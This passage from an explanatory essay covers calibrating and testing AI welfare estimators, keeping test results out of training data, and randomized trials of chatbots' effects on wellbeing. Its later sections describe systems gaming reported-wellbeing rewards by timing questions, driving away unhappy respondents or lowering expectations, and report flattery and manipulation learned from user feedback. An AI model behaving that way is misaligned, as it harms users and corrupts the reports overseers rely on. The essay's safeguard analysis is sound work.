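C has the wrong sign because the fitted line crosses zero at a score of 2.3, so every event with a lower score counts as a harm. The developer could find the estimator's true zero by having it score a person who experiences no event. If that score is 0, the line should pass through the origin, which gives the last column of the table. C now has the right sign, but the harm of B shrinks to a quarter of its measured size and the benefit of D more than doubles. No rising line can put B below A, so the developer has to find out why the estimator underrates the harm of B and then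 retrain the estimator.

A developer should therefore check several things besides ranking accuracy, starting with how often the estimator gets the sign right for events whose measured effect is clearly above or below zero.

To check whether predicted effects are the right size, the developer can plot measured effects against them. The best-fitting line should have a slope of 1. A slope of 0.5 means that real differences between events are half as large as predicted. The events used for anchoring can't provide this check, because least squares makes their slope exactly 1. It is a better test to leave an event out of the fit and then predict it. If the developer fits the line to A, C and D alone, it predicts −0.24 for B, and the error is even larger than before.

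Errors can also cancel between groups. An estimator might predict that men and women in the German panel both lost 0.77 points in the first year after moving from a job into unemployment. If the groups were equally large, that prediction would be right on average, but it would understate the harm to men by 0.22 points and overstate the harm to women by the same amount.

Finally, the developer should compare each error with the noise in the measurement by calculating

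z = (predicted effect − measured effect) / standard error of the measured effect.

If the predictions were perfect, about 95% of these z values would lie between −2 and 2. The fitted line misses B by 0.48 points. If the measured effect came from a trial with 50 people per group, its standard error would be about 0.4 and z about 1.2, so the estimator might be right and the miss due to sampling error in the trial. With 19,000 people per group, the standard error would be 0.02 and z about 24, and the estimator would clearly be wrong. For the same reason, the developer should give precise effects more weight than imprecise ones when fitting the line.

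The scores are noisy too, because a language model may score the same event differently when the wording changes. This noise makes the fitted line too flat, and averaging the scores of several descriptions of each event would reduce it.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

The difficulty of a test depends on which data the developer holds out. Heffner and colleagues built a model to predict people's happiness after a chat. They fitted it to two of each person's three conversations and tested it on the third. This shows whether the model works on a new conversation from a person whose other conversations were used to fit it. Applying it to the journal writers was a harder test, because both the people and the task were new.

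A planner will ask a welfare estimator about events it has never seen, so it needs an even harder test, in which the developer holds out whole kinds of events. If the test set includes layoffs after a factory closure, the developer must also remove other job losses from the training set. Otherwise the estimator could pass by repeating what it learned about unemployment in general.

If an estimator is built on a language model, the model's training text may also include the results used to test the estimator. That text probably includes papers on unemployment and lottery winners, as well as press releases and blog posts about them. Removing a study from the developer's own data doesn't help if the underlying model was trained on it. A developer with access to the training text can search it for the study's title, numbers and distinctive phrases. Otherwise, the developer can prompt the model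 with only the study's name and ask for the findings. If the model gives them correctly, the study is no use as a test, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the study wasn't in the training text.

The safest tests use trials whose results came out after the model's training text ends. Zhao and colleagues ran their trial from May to July 2026, so a model whose training text ends in April 2026 can't have been trained on the results. The text may include earlier trials in which people gave up social media, but an estimator should be able to generalize from those to the effect of giving up AI. The developer should publish the predictions before the results appear. The tests should also include trials that find no effect, because without them an estimator that always predicts an effect would look better than it is.

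### Trials of what AI does to people's wellbeing

Even an accurate estimator might not improve anyone's life, for example if people ignore the planner's suggestions. To find out whether it does, researchers have to randomly assign people to use a system or not, and later ask both groups how they are. Some recent chatbot trials show how to do this and what can go wrong.

The closest model is a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The rate was above 60% even for high-stakes advice.

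People who received the advice didn't feel better than the control group. Immediately after the conversation, their score on a combined wellbeing measure was 0.09 lower than the control group's. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, at similar rates in every group, so dropout probably doesn't explain the lack of a measured benefit.

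People who followed the chatbot's advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 on the combined measure. But the same was true in the hobby control group, where the difference was 0.17. Without that group, the trial would have looked like a success. People who act on advice may already have been ready to change, or may be inclined to report that things are going well. Luettgau and colleagues also asked whether the advice had made people feel better, and the two groups gave similar answers.

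The trial is a limited test of AI advice in general. It used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and each person had only one conversation, with harmful replies filtered out. Everyone in the trial talked to the chatbot, so the follow-up can't show whether doing so had lasting benefits regardless of the topic.

The effects of a chatbot can change with longer use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act more like a friend and others more distant. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Friendly versions also put people in a slightly better mood right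 after a chat, but after four weeks the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A developer who relied on ratings from the first conversation would have chosen the friendly versions, with no detectable benefit to people's emotional health.

Zhao and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. About half of the 625 participants stopped for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03), and that group also reported meeting more people in person. The trial found no clear effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing, so a developer who tracked only an overall score would have missed the change in loneliness.

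The effect on loneliness is less certain than it sounds. It was one of several main outcomes, and the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect an effect three times as large. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, and those asked to stop for two weeks could earn $80, compared with $5.71 in the control group. The two-week group may therefore have felt they ought to report some improvement. The researchers asked the control group to stop for a day partly to reduce this difference in expectations. 74% of the control group finished the trial, compared with 86% of the two-week group, but the estimates hardly changed when the researchers gave extra weight to people similar to those who had dropped out.

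A study without a suitable comparison group can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. On average they became slightly less lonely, but everyone used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain the change. People who used it more were lonelier, but their loneliness may have led them to use it more. After adjustment for time spent chatting, users of the voice versions were slightly less lonely than users of the text version. But the voice versions had led people to chat for longer, so this adjustment could reintroduce some of the bias that random assignment removes.

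Companies that measure only their own users face a worse problem, because they have no control group. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), from a team that includes staff of the company Slingshot AI, followed 1,284 new users of the mental health chatbot Ash for four weeks without one. The users began with below-average life satisfaction, and people who start low tend to score higher the next time even if nothing has changed. With a reliability of 0.6, a group that starts two points below average will on average score 0.8 points higher when asked again. The lack of a control group can also hide a benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial designed to test whether a wellbeing chatbot raised US college students' wellbeing or protected them from a decline. If wellbeing falls during exams, an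 app that prevents half of the fall will look harmful in a before-and-after comparison.

### When reports become the target

In these trials, the chatbots were not rewarded for a good answer. A system trained to raise reported wellbeing can do so without making anyone better off.

One way is to change how people answer. Suppose the catering firm's system asks staff whether they had a good evening, and gets a higher reward when they say they did. It might learn to ask just after payday, or after a cheerful message. If it also controls the order of the questions, it can move the answers a lot, as the political questions did in the Gallup poll.

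It can also change who replies. If it annoys unhappy staff until most of them stop replying, the average rating rises even though nobody is better off. Even researchers who want everyone to answer lose many respondents. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI answered a second survey about a year after the first. The study uses a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to reply and adjusts the results to match. This works only if the model of who replies is right.

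It is harder to prevent a system from raising reported satisfaction by lowering people's expectations. A system could repeatedly warn catering staff that free weekends are rare in their industry, until they are grateful for one a month. Their answers would be sincere, and their satisfaction might really be higher. Whether they would be better off depends on the theory of welfare.

Chatbot developers have run into related problems. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said that an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In simulations by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), chatbots trained on user feedback learned to manipulate the few users who rewarded manipulation and to behave normally with the rest, a pattern that average ratings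 would hide.

Recommender systems provide a longer record, though companies publish little of it. In a 2021 blog post, Cristos Goodrow of YouTube explained that the company asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trained a model to predict how other viewers would answer. It held back some of the answers to check the predictions. This is a good way to find out whether a model predicts survey answers badly, but it can't detect a change in what the answers mean. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* treats questionnaire answers as directly reflecting the user's true satisfaction. That may be reasonable for a short video, but someone can enjoy every video and still regret spending the evening watching them.

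Even a planner that can't influence the answers will tend to pick options that its estimator overrates. Suppose it compares 100 equally good options, and the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The option with the highest estimate will look about 1.25 points better than it is. This error grows with the number of options the planner searches, so good average accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee good decisions.

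The most useful safeguard is to have someone independent of the system choose whom to ask, when and in what words, and follow up people who have stopped using it. It also helps to keep at least one measure out of training. If staff report better evenings but more of them quit, something is wrong with the reports or with the system. Kirk and colleagues used a behavioral check of this kind by letting people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Those who did had reported more sadness about parting from it, which supports the self-reports. Asking questions later is another safeguard, since the friendly chatbots' advantage had mostly faded after 20 sessions. None of these safeguards would catch a system that gradually lowers people's expectations. To detect that, researchers would have to ask users what they hope for and compare their answers with those of people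 who don't use the system.

### Proposals to build AI around wellbeing

Several recent proposals would make wellbeing a goal for AI developers, but most include little testing so far. The essay in The Gradient calls for wellbeing-based tests and training data. It notes that an app has data on only a small part of a user's life, and suggests that language models could help by inferring emotions from messages or interviewing users about the app's effects. The diary studies suggest that models can partly infer a person's mood this way but judge its strength poorly.

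A simpler idea is to ask users after every conversation. In amandango's *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, people rate how an interaction made them feel, whether it left them more able to make their own choices, and whether they achieved what they wanted. A public website ranks AI products by these ratings. The post introducing the tool reports no results. Asking several questions is sensible, but short-term ratings would favour the friendly chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Companies could also raise their rankings by asking their happiest customers to vote.

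The most formal proposal comes from Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*. They score flourishing, F, on physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They define the "return on flourishing" of a project as ΔF/C, the change in flourishing divided by the resources invested. They would also have AI systems maximize

R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is a conventional goal such as profit or engagement, and α and β set the importance of each.

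Ruan and colleagues intend ΔF to measure what a project contributes compared with what would have happened without it. But their formula subtracts flourishing at the start from flourishing at the end, so it would also count any improvement that would have happened anyway. F is also a weighted sum, so a large gain in income could make up for a loss of friendships. They want to prevent this with separate limits on losses in each area. The weights aren't based on data. Ruan and colleagues say the framework has had no field trial and isn't ready to serve as an AI system's reward, and they suggest starting with pilots in businesses.

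Ruan and colleagues also describe the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has been used to test 28 models. It scores their answers on seven areas of life and combines the scores with a geometric mean, so that a low score in one area lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. For three areas with scores of 90, 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 63 but the geometric mean is 43. The models did worst on faith, character and meaning. The benchmark tests whether a model's answers look supportive of a good life, but not whether people who follow them live better.

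In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for AI that supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. They worry that such systems could become paternalistic by pushing everyone towards one idea of a good life, so they want users and communities to choose the goals. This suits a personal assistant with one user, but the catering firm's system has to weigh the cook's loss against her colleague's. If each of them defines wellbeing for herself, the system still needs a common unit to compare their losses.
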